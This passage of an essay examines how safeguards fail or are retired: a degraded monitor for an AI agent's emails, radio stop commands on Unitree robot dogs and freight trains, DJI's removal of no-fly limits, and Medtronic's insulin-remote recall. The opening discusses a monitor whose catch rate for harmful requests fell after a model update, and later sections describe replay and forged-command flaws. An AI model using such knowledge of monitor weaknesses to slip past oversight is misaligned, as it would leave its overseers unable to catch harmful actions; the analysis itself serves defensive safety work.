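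A stale monitor can be worse than none because people rely on it. Suppose a company lets an agent send emails without approval because its monitor catches 74% of harmful requests. Without the monitor, the company would have a person approve every email. If an update like the one to Mistral's chat model cuts the catch rate to 37%, the share of harmful requests that get through rises from about 26% to about 63%, and the company still doesn't require approval.

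Too many alarms can do similar damage. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails that could have warned them about Power Peg. Reviewers will probably stop reading alarms carefully once they find that nearly all of them are false.

But if nobody has relaxed other safeguards because of the monitor, catching 37% of harmful requests is better than catching none. The operator can then leave the monitor running while engineers repair it, as long as everyone who relied on it knows it no longer counts as a safeguard. If the operator can't be sure everyone knows, it's safer to switch the monitor off and bring back the approvals.

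## Stop commands sent by radio: Unitree robot dogs and freight trains

Claude's test phrase worked for anyone who sent it, and some physical machines have stop commands with the same weakness. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, gave its Go1 robot dog a radio cut-off that strangers could trigger. On North American freight trains, the driver can radio a device at the rear to apply the brakes, but the device can't verify that a command came from the driver. Anthropic could disable its phrase without putting anyone in danger, but disabling a stop command that people still rely on would endanger them.

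### The Go1's radio cut-off

Unitree's Go1 robot dog, released in 2021, weighs 12 kilograms and can move about as fast as a running person. The *GO1 User Manual* (2021) describes the power cut-off as an emergency measure for developers, who may lose control of the robot while testing their own software. When the user holds down a button for a second, the robot loses power and drops, so Unitree tells users to secure it beforehand with a protective frame and rope.

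Vice's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch for Submachine Gun–Wielding Robot Dog* reports that every Unitree dog came with a receiver for the cut-off signal, but only some came with the remote control that sends it. Owners without the remote had a cut-off they couldn't use and may not have known about.

In 2022 the security researcher Kevin Finisterre copied the remote's signal and sent it from a handheld radio device. The robot seized up and fell. Vice expected the copied signal to work on other people's dogs too, so a stranger nearby could probably have made one fall without ever seeing its remote.

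Finisterre announced this as "good news" because a video of a robot dog with a submachine gun on its back had recently alarmed many people. Anyone facing such a robot would want a way to stop it. But the same signal would also drop a dog inspecting a damaged building or carrying equipment down a flight of stairs. The cut-off is also a rough way to stop the robot. Weston Robot's user guide, *Go1 Robot Dog*, tells users to lower it into a lying position before switching it off.

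### The remote-access service

In March 2025 Finisterre and another researcher, Andreas Makris, published details of a more serious problem in the Go1. Whenever the robot started, it connected over the internet to CloudSail, a commercial service for remotely controlling equipment that is otherwise hard to reach. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-2894 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, explains that Unitree, or anyone else with a valid key, could take complete control of a robot and use it to get into its owner's network. Unitree hadn't mentioned the service in the robot's documentation or let owners choose whether to use it.

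AHA! tentatively scored the flaw's severity at 6.1 out of 10, a moderate score that reflects the need for a key. That may be too low, because according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found a public web interface could see where the robots were and watch live video from their cameras without logging in. The researchers found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been exposed at some point. They couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool, and Makris thought "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming" was also possible.

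Two days after the researchers went public, Unitree revoked the key. Revocation means withdrawing trust from a key, certificate or program so that it no longer works. It had a big advantage over a firmware update here because it protected every Go1 at once, including those whose owners never heard about the problem.

But the program still ran every time a robot started, even after Unitree revoked the key. AHA! warned that the exposure would return if Unitree issued another key, and advised owners to disable the program by logging in to one of the robot's onboard computers and typing commands. That computer had a widely known default password. Heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that changing the password is little help, because some of the robot's scripts rely on the default and stop working properly without it.

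Unitree told Axios that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that the company had completely shut down the service, and that many robots on the market have something similar. If the shutdown is permanent, the leftover program is harmless. Owners have to trust Unitree that it is permanent, but they could check for themselves whether the program had been removed.

### Who maintains a superseded robot

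Unitree released the Go1's successor, the Go2, in July 2023, according to iFixit's *Unitree Go2*. AHA!'s timeline begins on 2 December 2023, with a message to Unitree on Twitter about a suspected backdoor. Unitree revoked the key on 23 March 2025, almost sixteen months after that message, and didn't announce it. In Unitree's defence, the first report was an unconfirmed suspicion on social media, and the first email in the timeline is from the day before the key was revoked. Once the company was paying attention, probably because of publicity, it could evidently act within a day or two.

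Responsibility for the old robot was split. Unitree controlled the key, but owners had to deal with the program on the robot themselves, following instructions from volunteers. Dealers offer some support but can't revoke Unitree's keys. The *GO1 User Manual* from the German distributor MYBOTSHOP, for example, tells customers to consult either Unitree or MYBOTSHOP when in doubt.

The radio cut-off is harder to fix because it works without any online service that Unitree could shut down. Someone would have to alter each robot, and nobody seems to have published a way to do it. Disconnecting the receiver would take nothing away from an owner who never had the remote, but an owner who uses it would first need another way to stop the robot.

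Unitree said in 2025 that its newer models were more secure and that the Go1's flaw didn't affect them. Researchers have since found other flaws in those models.

| Reported | Models | Problem | Repair, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Go1 | A copied radio signal cuts the power | None known |
| March 2025 | Go1 | Anyone with a key can take control remotely | Key revoked, but owners must disable the program |
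| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Anyone nearby can take control over Bluetooth | Unitree said it had finished most fixes |
| February 2026 | All models then on sale | Outsiders may be able to alter firmware updates | None confirmed |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Anyone nearby can take control over Bluetooth | New firmware reportedly fixes it |

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) gives Makris and Finisterre's account of the September 2025 flaw. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a robot on their Wi-Fi, and one infected robot could infect others nearby. It affected two humanoids as well as two dogs because the models share software, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. The researchers contacted Unitree in May, made little progress, and got no more replies after July.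 They published on 20 September. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future".

The February 2026 flaw affects how the robots receive repairs. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), outsiders can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates and could alter an update that a robot might still trust. At that point, nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered update onto a robot.

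Unitree handled the next report better. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over the G1 humanoid through its Bluetooth set-up. Unitree had already fixed a related weakness in its cloud service in July. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version closed the hole (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly closes it (Modern Robotics, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026), but Laflamme hasn't tested it. He praised the company's quick response and earned $6,700 in rewards. But the G1 is a current product, so this is weak evidence about how Unitree would treat a new report on the Go1.

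Poor maintenance extends beyond Unitree. Modern Robotics also describes a new public database of flaws in robots and related software. Only about half of its robot entries (127 of 255) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of its entries for AI software, though some of the other robot flaws may have been fixed without a record.

### The brake link on freight trains

A freight train's brakes come on when the air pressure falls in a pipe that runs the length of the train. The driver can lower the pressure from the locomotive, but the change takes time to travel along a train that may be more than two miles long, and a blockage can keep it from reaching the rear. So railways put a device on the last car that can also let air out when the driver sends it a radio command.

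This end-of-train device replaced the caboose, the crew's car at the back. It also reports the brake pressure and whether the rear of the train is moving. Stephens (2025), in *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*, says the device normally reports about every 40 seconds, and immediately if something changes.

Each radio message contains an error check, a number that the sender calculates from the rest of the message. A simple version would add up the digits and send the last digit of the total. The message 4-7-2 adds up to 13, so its check digit is 3. If interference turns the 7 into a 1, the total becomes 7, which doesn't match the check digit, so the receiver discards the message. But a stranger who knows the rule can send 9-9-9 with the correct check digit, 7. The check on real trains is more elaborate, but it involves no secret, so anyone who knows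 the rule can still forge a message that passes.

On 10 July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a warning about a flaw in the radio link to the last car of a train. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-1727, with a severity of 8.1 out of 10, or 7.2 on a newer scale. An attacker within radio range could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. CISA knew of no attacks on the link. Its general advice includes using firewalls and keeping equipment off the internet, but these measures do little to protect a radio receiver on the last car.

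### Twenty years of warnings

SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* describes the delay, relying mostly on the account of Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits. Smith found the flaw in 2012 and spent several years with a predecessor of CISA trying to get the Association of American Railroads (AAR) to fix it. Smith recently learned that someone had already reported it to the AAR in 2005. The other researcher, Eric Reuter, found it independently and presented it at a hacker conference in 2018. Smith submitted the findings again in 2024, and the advisory followed a year later.

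Smith says the AAR would not accept laboratory evidence and wanted proof from the real world. An outsider would struggle to provide that, since sending false brake commands to a working train could injure people. The AAR was much better placed to run the test because its subsidiary, MxV Rail, tests railway equipment.

*U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, reports that in 2016 the AAR's head of security questioned the need to act because the industry had never had "a cyber-driven derailment" outside of testing. Past accidents are a good guide to future ones when the hazard is worn rails, but a much weaker guide when it is a deliberate attack, because attacks that have never happened can become daily events as soon as someone wants to carry them out.

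CISA and Smith disagree about how bad an attack could be. Smith says that equipment costing less than $500 could stop trains from far away and shut down the national railway system. CISA told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the tracks, specialized equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes a widespread attack less likely. Smith is probably right that one determined person could stop one train. A national shutdown seems much harder because an attacker would need transmitters within range of many trains.

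In a similar attack in Poland in August 2023, somebody broadcast false stop signals and disrupted about 20 trains. The trains could not check who sent the signal, a weakness that was already public knowledge. Gizmodo's *Poland's Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack* describes one freight train that stopped and then got permission to continue once staff confirmed there was no danger. The false stops seem to have caused little besides delays, but a sudden brake command at the rear of a long American freight train could be more dangerous.

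The brake link always had a clear owner, which the Go1's leftover program arguably lacked. An AAR committee maintains the standard, and several manufacturers build equipment to it. Sharing a standard made a repair harder in one way, because a manufacturer that changed its messages alone would have made devices incompatible with everyone else's. Siemens says it plans no software fix for its existing devices because the weakness is in the standard, and that the long-term solution is new equipment.

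### Replacing 70,000 devices

The AAR has chosen a new radio standard for the link. Ondas (2025), a supplier that led the standard's development, announced the decision in April 2025, saying it would improve security. Ondas estimates that about 25,000 locomotives and 45,000 rear devices need upgrading and expected upgrades to begin in 2026. FDD gives 2027 as the earliest date. Ondas's date is probably optimistic, since the company hopes to sell the new radios.

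According to CyberInsider's *CISA Warns of 12-Year-Old Flaw That Could Halt Trains Across the US*, Smith thinks the replacement could take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. That is at least $100,000 for each of the 70,000 devices. This seems very high for a radio, so the estimate either includes a lot of other work or is too high.

During the changeover, old and new locomotives and rear devices will have to work together, so the new devices will probably have to accept the old messages for some years. While they do, an attacker can still send those messages, and a railway that has paid for new equipment may be no safer. Railways can't safely turn off the old messages until every locomotive and rear device that might be coupled together has the new radio. The old command needs a firm retirement date, or a few neglected locomotives could keep it in use for decades.

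### Who should be able to stop a machine

An emergency stop should work immediately for anyone who sees the danger. But if it works remotely, it should work only for authorized people, because otherwise a stranger could stop the machine from a hiding place. Any restriction that blocks strangers will occasionally also block someone with a real emergency.

Suppose a machine has *n* real emergencies a year, and a check on the sender's identity makes the stop command fail in a share *q* of them. If each failure does harm *D*, the check causes *nqD* of harm a year. If it also prevents *f* false stops a year, each doing harm *C*, it is worth having when *fC* is greater than *nqD*.

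Suppose there are ten emergencies a year, the check fails once in 1,000 uses, and a failed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one. The check is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten false stops a year. If it fails only once in 100,000 uses, preventing one false stop every ten years is enough. Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on its reliability, which engineers can measure. The number of false stops is much harder to estimate. Attackers can also choose the moment when a stop does the most harm, so *C* may be larger than the harm from an accidental stop.

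The conflict is milder than it first appears for the train link, because only the train's own driver needs to send the command. A reliable check on the sender would shut out nobody who is entitled to use the link. Railways haven't added one mostly because changing so many devices is expensive and difficult. Poland's stop signal is a harder case, because it is meant to halt every nearby train at once, and so many people may need to send it that a shared secret would not stay secret.

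A physical button needs no identification check, since a person has to be next to the machine to press it. Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) makes this comparison with the emergency brake handle in a passenger car, which only someone on board can pull. People can misuse a handle, but only on one train at a time and with a fair chance of getting caught. A button works very well on a robot that is standing still or moving slowly, but it is less useful on a robot dog that can outrun most people and useless at the back of a freight train, where nobody is riding.

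Authenticated radio requires each command to carry a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate. The code must change every time, for example by including a counter. Otherwise, an attacker could record a valid message and send it again. Finisterre stopped the robot dog by copying the signal. The makers of insulin pumps with remote controls had to deal with the same problem.

The drawback is that someone has to manage the keys. A rear device may be coupled behind a different locomotive each week, perhaps another company's, and the two must agree on a key before the train leaves. Remotes also get lost, and a stop command shouldn't fail because a certificate has expired. A badly designed login can even help an attacker. Modern Robotics reports three flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi send commands, including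 the emergency stop, without a password. Another let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix for any of the three.

Short range is a weak protection, because a remote that works at 100 metres may just have a weak transmitter, and an attacker can use a stronger one. CyberInsider says that false brake commands can reach a train from several miles away, or farther from high ground. Even where the range is short, as with Bluetooth, an infected Unitree robot could infect others nearby. A short range still reduces the number of possible attackers, so it's a sensible addition to a check on the sender.

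The last option is to stop when a signal is lost. The controller regularly sends an authenticated message that means "carry on", and the machine stops if the messages cease. The control fails closed, because the machine also stops if the remote's battery dies or its key expires. An attacker can still stop the machine by jamming the radio, and no code can prevent that. But with an ordinary stop command, jamming would keep the operator from stopping the machine, which is usually worse.

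Radio messages often get lost. A train that sent one every 40 seconds would send 2,160 a day. If 1% were lost at random and the train braked after every loss, it would brake about 22 times a day. Braking only after three losses in a row would cut that to about once every fifteen months, but the train could then travel for up to two minutes after a real loss of contact. Losses also cluster, since a long tunnel can block every message for several minutes. Sending messages more often would shorten the delay before braking, but it wouldn't help in the tunnel.

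A gentler response makes these false alarms easier to tolerate. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a guide to widely used drone software, lists responses ranging from a warning to shutting off the motors at once, with hovering, returning and landing in between. It also describes a short delay in which the operator can notice the problem and cancel the response. A robot dog that loses its signal could stop walking and lie down, and cut its power only if lying down fails.

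A sensible design for a robot like the Go1 would probably include a stop button on the body, an authenticated remote for the operator, and an automatic response that makes the robot lie down when it loses the signal. This wouldn't help a bystander who is too afraid of the robot to go near it. A radio receiver can't distinguish a frightened bystander from a prankster, so a remote stop that works for one will work for the other. Designers could make pranks less harmful by letting strangers trigger only the gentle stop. But if the operator can cancel that stop, it offers little protection from an operator who means harm, and if the operator can't, a stranger can keep the robot on the ground indefinitely.

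## Removing no-fly limits from DJI drones

For about a decade, DJI, a Chinese maker of civilian drones, prevented its drones from flying in places such as airports and prisons. In 2024 and 2025 it replaced this block with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI made the change across a large fleet with an app update, whereas railways will need years to retire their old brake command because they have to replace the equipment.

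Unlike most of the owners in the earlier cases, DJI understood the no-fly limits, planned their removal and explained its reasons. But drones can still hit aircraft, so removing the limits makes sense only if something else now prevents collisions, or if the limits never prevented them very well.

### How the limits worked

DJI's system used geofencing, which restricts what a device does based on its location. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the pilot if the drone was in or near a zone, and the drone would not take off in one or enter one.

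DJI introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013, when there were few rules for consumer drones. In January 2015 a government employee crashed a drone, apparently a DJI Phantom, beside the White House. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI responded with an update that blocked flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Most owners could skip the update, but they would then miss later features.

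That November DJI announced a bigger expansion, with an update it called mandatory. It added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadiums, and let people with a good reason to fly unlock some zones themselves with a phone number or credit card. To fly in the strictest zones, someone with permission had to write to DJI, according to DroneLife (2016). DJI later redrew its airport zones as three-dimensional "bow tie" shapes based on the risks to aircraft taking off and landing (Sensors and Systems).

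DJI described the system as "advisory only" in 2016 and as educational in 2025, but it did more than advise, since it could prevent a drone's motors from starting. Pilots could still get around it with an unlocking code or a hack, as a former member of a counter-drone team notes in Commercial UAV News. The limits were therefore good at preventing mistakes but did little to stop a determined pilot.

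### What DJI changed

DJI (2024) announced the change on 4 January 2024 for ten European countries, including Britain, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. The change began in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) said it would replace its own map with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turn the old no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones".

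DJI switched to official maps and also stopped its drones from refusing to fly in restricted zones, but some of its reasons support only the new maps. From January 2024, European rules required drone makers to let users download and display official maps. In the US, DJI's airport zones followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's zones, which confused pilots. Official maps would address both issues even if the drones still refused to fly.

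The delays were a better reason to end refusals. A pilot near an airport could get instant permission through the FAA's automated system and then have to wait while someone at DJI reviewed a second application by hand. DJI argued that this was unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. That's a serious problem, although DJI could perhaps have reduced the delays by unlocking a drone automatically once the FAA had approved the flight. Ending the zones also saved DJI money on staff, according to The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*.

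DJI argued more broadly that regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing. They had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, a radio broadcast that identifies a drone and its operator, much like a license plate. DJI said this made enforcement much easier than it had been in 2013.

The US was considering a ban on DJI's products at the time, and some people suspected a political motive for removing the limits. heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* left the question open. DJI denied having a political motive, and the denial is fairly believable because the company had started the same change in Europe a year earlier.

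DJI announced the American removal on the day it began, so the only warning airports and police had was the European example. The change reached each drone only after its owner connected the app to the internet and pressed "Update". Drones whose owners never did so presumably still have the old map and its no-fly limits, and DJI doesn't seem to have published how many there are.

### The collision over Los Angeles

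DJI's removal of the limits looked very badly timed. Wildfires had been burning in Los Angeles since 7 January, and two days later a drone hit a plane that was fighting them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) says that Peter Akemann launched the drone from the top of a parking structure to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, and it then struck a "Super Scooper" from Quebec with two crew members on board. Epstein's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced* (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro. It made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the wing. The crew landed safely, but the plane was grounded for four days.

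DJI's removal of the limits can't have caused the drone's collision with the firefighting plane, because the flight took place four days before DJI removed them in the United States. The FAA had temporarily banned drones near the fires, and DJI's old system was supposed to handle temporary bans. But DJI said that the old software would have blocked such a flight only if the user had first let the drone download the updated list of restrictions (*The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*).

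NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025) reported that Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on the geofencing and that it had failed. The Justice Department's account doesn't mention geofencing, and nobody seems to have published whether the drone had the current list. If the drone didn't have it, the system worked as designed, but the design was poorly suited to wildfires, where a ban may be only hours old. If the drone did have it, the system failed to stop the flight. Either way, the collision is evidence against the old limits more than against removing them.

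DJI's removal of its no-fly limits may also illustrate a drawback of having them. A pilot who expects the drone to refuse has less reason to check the rules, and can go on expecting that after the limits are gone. In *Sentencing Letter* (Haub, 2025), a defence lawyer says a client flew near a Homeland Security office in Portland in September 2025, believing that the "Chinese manufactured drone" wouldn't operate in a restricted area. The letter doesn't name the brand, and defendants have an obvious interest in claiming such a belief. But if it was a DJI drone, the client was probably relying on a safeguard that DJI had begun removing eight months earlier.

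### Sightings before and after

The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, from pilots, the public and police (FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*). Reports tend to rise in warm weather, so it is fairest to compare the same months of different years. First-quarter reports rose about 26%, from 327 in 2024 to 411 in 2025 (Drone Industry Review, 2025). They then fell to 320 in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2024, before DJI removed the limits (Magill, 2026, *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*).

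If the removal had caused the jump, reports would probably have stayed high as more owners updated. A more likely cause is the scare over mysterious drones in New Jersey in December 2024 (The Debrief), which would have made people watch the sky and report what they saw. Second-quarter reports were also flat, at 617 in 2025 and 601 in 2026, though both quarters came after the removal.

This is only mildly reassuring. Many reports are unconfirmed and some are surely wrong. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York's JFK Airport, and an inspection found no damage to the plane. It is also impossible to tell from the totals which sightings involved DJI drones, or which of those flights the old limits would have blocked. If removing the limits led to ten more drones near runways every quarter, that could matter a great deal for safety, but the increase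 would not be noticeable in figures that moved by 84 from one winter to the next and then back by 91.

Drone use has also been changing for other reasons. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026) reports that 20% of crop-spraying operators had an unsafe encounter with a drone in 2025, up from 16% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. The rise began before DJI removed the limits in the US, and most farmland was probably never in a no-fly zone. More drones in the air would explain the rise better. The figures are also self-reported, and NASA, which collects voluntary aviation incident reports, warns that such reports aren't a random sample.

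The wildfire figures look worse. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the US Forest Service, reports 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, compared with a total of 125 over seven years. But 184 of the 218 were at two Los Angeles fires that started before DJI's change, and the FBI said that incidents there were well into double digits within the first few days. People were also looking for drones much harder than usual after the collision, when a task force brought in detection equipment and intercepted pilots, with 49 detections and intercepts in one day.

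That leaves 34 sightings at all other wildfires in 2025, nearly twice the seven-year average of about 18. Critics of the removal would expect this, but the numbers are small and depend on how many fires burn near cities.

DJI said that the European changes had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. Its former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to safety, but his posts, as quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), gave no figures either. DJI removed the refusals in ten European countries in January 2024 and kept them in many others for another year, so researchers could have compared how incidents changed in the two groups. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. DJI could have learned even more by counting how often pilots see the new warning and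 take off anyway, if its apps record that.

### Whether Remote ID makes up for it

The Forest Service sorts pilots who fly illegally near fires into "criminal, careless or clueless". Geofencing did little to stop the criminals, who could get around it. For the clueless, the real replacement for geofencing is the warning in the app, because Remote ID doesn't deter pilots who don't know they are breaking a rule. A clear warning will stop many of them if they read it.

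Careless pilots are the hard case because they can dismiss the warning. Remote ID deters them only if they expect to be caught. The civil penalty for flying a drone near a wildfire can reach $20,000, but if one illegal flight in 1,000 led to the full penalty, the average cost would be $20 a flight. Pilots can also face criminal charges, and the judge in Akemann's case imposed prison time to deter others. But most people don't know how likely they are to be caught, and someone worried about a friend's house, as Akemann reportedly was, may not think about it at all.

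Careless and clueless pilots seem to make up a good share of offenders. Newsday (2026) obtained a year of incident reports from near one Long Island airport and found real estate photographers and hobbyists among those responsible. During the 2026 World Cup, officials seized more than 50 drones near events in the US, and DroneLife (2026) attributed most of the problem to carelessness. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that one man facing charges had been trying to film a church in Houston. No-fly limits would probably have stopped many of these flights, as long as the drones' maps included the temporary bans.

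Remote ID also has gaps. Engadget notes that owners can switch it off on drones under 250 grams, which the old limits had covered. The drone that hit the Super Scooper was in that class and may not have been broadcasting, so the FBI said it would need "investigative means" to find the pilot. It found him within weeks, but the plane had already missed four days of firefighting. According to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025), Akemann admitted owning the drone only after agents had searched the house. He was sentenced to 14 days in prison, fined $9,500 and ordered to pay $147,000 in restitution. Even a drone that hits nothing can do harm, because firefighting aircraft may have to stop work for up to 15 minutes when someone spots one.

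Enforcement can be faster than this. The equipment in Los Angeles detected drones as soon as their owners switched them on, and it also located the controllers, so a team could go straight to the pilot. That works at a stadium or a major fire once the team is in place, but it would be very expensive to do everywhere DJI's map used to cover.

The no-fly limits also helped the police. The counter-drone specialist in Commercial UAV News recalls dozens of cases in which the team saw a drone switching on and off in restricted airspace while its pilot tried to work out why the motors wouldn't start. Officers could use the delay to reach the pilot before take-off. The specialist expected incidents to rise after DJI removed the limits and thought Remote ID too unreliable to use alone, partly because many older drones probably don't comply with it.

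Remote ID makes it easier to find and punish a pilot, but it doesn't prevent the flight as the refusal did, so it isn't a true compensating control. The warning fills only part of that gap. DJI's choice still seems reasonable in places where many flights are legal and a mistake usually does no harm. It is harder to defend at the end of a runway or over an active wildfire. DJI could have kept refusals for a short list of such places and given rescue services a way to unlock them in advance. Some staffing cost and some risk of blocking an important flight would have remained, but much less of both.

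### Rules since the removal

DJI could drop the limits because no law required them. In 2015 Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America. The bill stalled, and Leswing suggested at the time that this might not matter, since the industry seemed ready to handle the problem itself. A lawyer quoted in the same article thought that voluntary geofencing might help hold off "draconian legislation". If it did, the public got a safeguard that DJI could later remove instead of a lasting legal requirement.

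DJI doesn't appear to have restored the refusals anywhere, and recent American proposals take other approaches. In 2026 the FAA proposed letting operators of critical sites apply for flight restrictions up to 400 feet above their own property, which sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) likens to a "virtual no trespassing sign". A pilot could still ignore such a restriction. The FAA also punishes pilots after violations. It revoked the licence of one who flew in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago in September 2025 (FAA). The European Commission planned measures for 2026 to improve the identification and registration of civilian drones.

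China has gone much further in limiting flights. *Did the Ukraine war spark China’s ban on most civilian drone flights* (Wei, 2026) describes strict new rules that have disrupted casual flying in cities and made it harder to do industrial work such as inspecting power lines.

In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment in the US, proposed banning DJI drones with features such as thermal cameras, including models it had already approved (Popa 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). If Americans switch to other brands, it will be even harder to tell how removing the no-fly limits affected the number of dangerous flights. DJI could also have less reason to maintain its American app, which the warnings depend on just as the refusals to fly did.

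## Recalling a remote control for insulin pumps

Medtronic, a medical device maker, could not change its older insulin pumps through an app the way DJI could change its drones. To retire a remote control that some people used with the pumps, it had to find those people and ask them to change a setting and post the remote back. The recall stayed open for more than five and a half years.

An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin throughout the day. The user can take an extra dose, called a bolus, around a meal. Medtronic (2018) likened the remote control to a key fob and said it let people take a bolus discreetly, without touching the pump. The remote was optional, and new pumps came with the remote feature switched off.

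### From advice to collection

In late May 2018, outside researchers told Medtronic that a stranger could record the remote's radio signal while the owner was taking a dose and replay it later to make the pump deliver another. Kevin Finisterre had used the same method to stop a robot dog, but with a pump, the extra insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed MMT-500/MMT-503 Remote Controllers (Update A)* (2018) credits Billy Rios, Jesse Young and Jonathan Butts with the discovery. It rates the severity at 5.3 out of 10 and notes that an attack would take a high level of skill.

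Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notification* (2018), a letter dated 7 August, let customers keep using the remote. It advised them to turn off the Easy Bolus setting whenever they didn't intend to use it, watch for the pump's alerts, and cancel any dose they hadn't requested. Medtronic described this as the lowest level of recall. The company had no safer remote to offer, because no other model worked with these pumps.

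The letter listed six conditions for an attack, but anyone who used the remote had presumably already met three of them by switching on the remote option, registering a remote and turning on Easy Bolus. The list therefore probably made an attack sound less likely than it was. The attacker still had to be nearby twice, to record the signal and later to replay it, and the user had to ignore the pump's alert, which someone asleep might well miss.

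In November 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. Medtronic went further in autumn 2021, when its *Urgent Medical Device Recall* told users to stop using the remote immediately, disconnect it from the pump and return it in prepaid packaging. Medtronic had decided that the risks outweighed the benefits, although it said its information about the risk had not changed. It had received no reports of injuries.

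Medtronic also disclosed in the new letter that in 2018 it had written only to people whose pumps were under warranty. Because the product was so old, that probably left out many owners. This time it wrote to everyone it believed had bought a remote and might still be using one of the pumps.

The two recalls covered 231,732 remotes in the United States and abroad. RegDataLab's copies of the FDA records list 141,519 units of the MMT-503 (*Z-0178-2020 Class I Terminated*) and 90,213 of the older MMT-500 (*Z-0177-2020 Class I Terminated*). Both recalls ended on 29 March 2024. The records don't show how many remotes were returned.

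### The pumps that stayed in use

Medtronic handled the pumps themselves differently. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that a stranger could connect to many of the older pumps by radio and change their settings, making them deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. Medtronic couldn't update these pumps, so the FDA advised patients to switch to newer models, and Medtronic offered replacements. According to MassDevice, Rios and Butts had negotiated with Medtronic and regulators for months without getting a fix, and then built a smartphone app to show how the flaw could kill someone.

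The American Hospital Association (2019) reported an estimate that 4,000 US patients were using the affected pumps. But FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT523 Insulin Pump* (2020) lists 23,221 units for that one model. If both figures are right, at most about one in six of the pumps sold was still in use. A manufacturer's sales records can therefore greatly overstate how many people it needs to reach, and they don't show which buyers still use their pumps.

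Medtronic wrote to pump owners again in January 2023 (Medtronic, *Urgent*, 2023). It asked them to take precautions and return a form, even if they had answered the first letter, and told them they did not have to replace the pump.

| | Remotes | Older pumps |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | August 2018 | June 2019 |
| FDA class | I | II |
| Latest instruction | Stop using and return (2021) | Take precautions, replacement optional (2023) |
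| Reported injuries | None | None |
| Last recorded status | Closed March 2024 | Open (model 523) |

The recall classes look reversed if judged only by what an attacker could do. The flaw in the pumps lets an attacker change settings as well as deliver a dose, but the pumps got the milder class, and owners may keep them.

Recalling the remote rather than the pump makes more sense when you consider what the owners would lose. They can press the buttons on the pump if they don't have the remote, but they need a prescription to replace the pump itself. Some owners also had a reason to keep the pump they had. A contributor to the forum thread *Medtronic pump users* was using the same flaw to run Loop, an app that automates insulin delivery, and considered a bent tube a vastly greater danger than hackers. Medtronic was unable to repair the flaw, and a repair would have removed a feature that this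 person found useful.

### How a recall works

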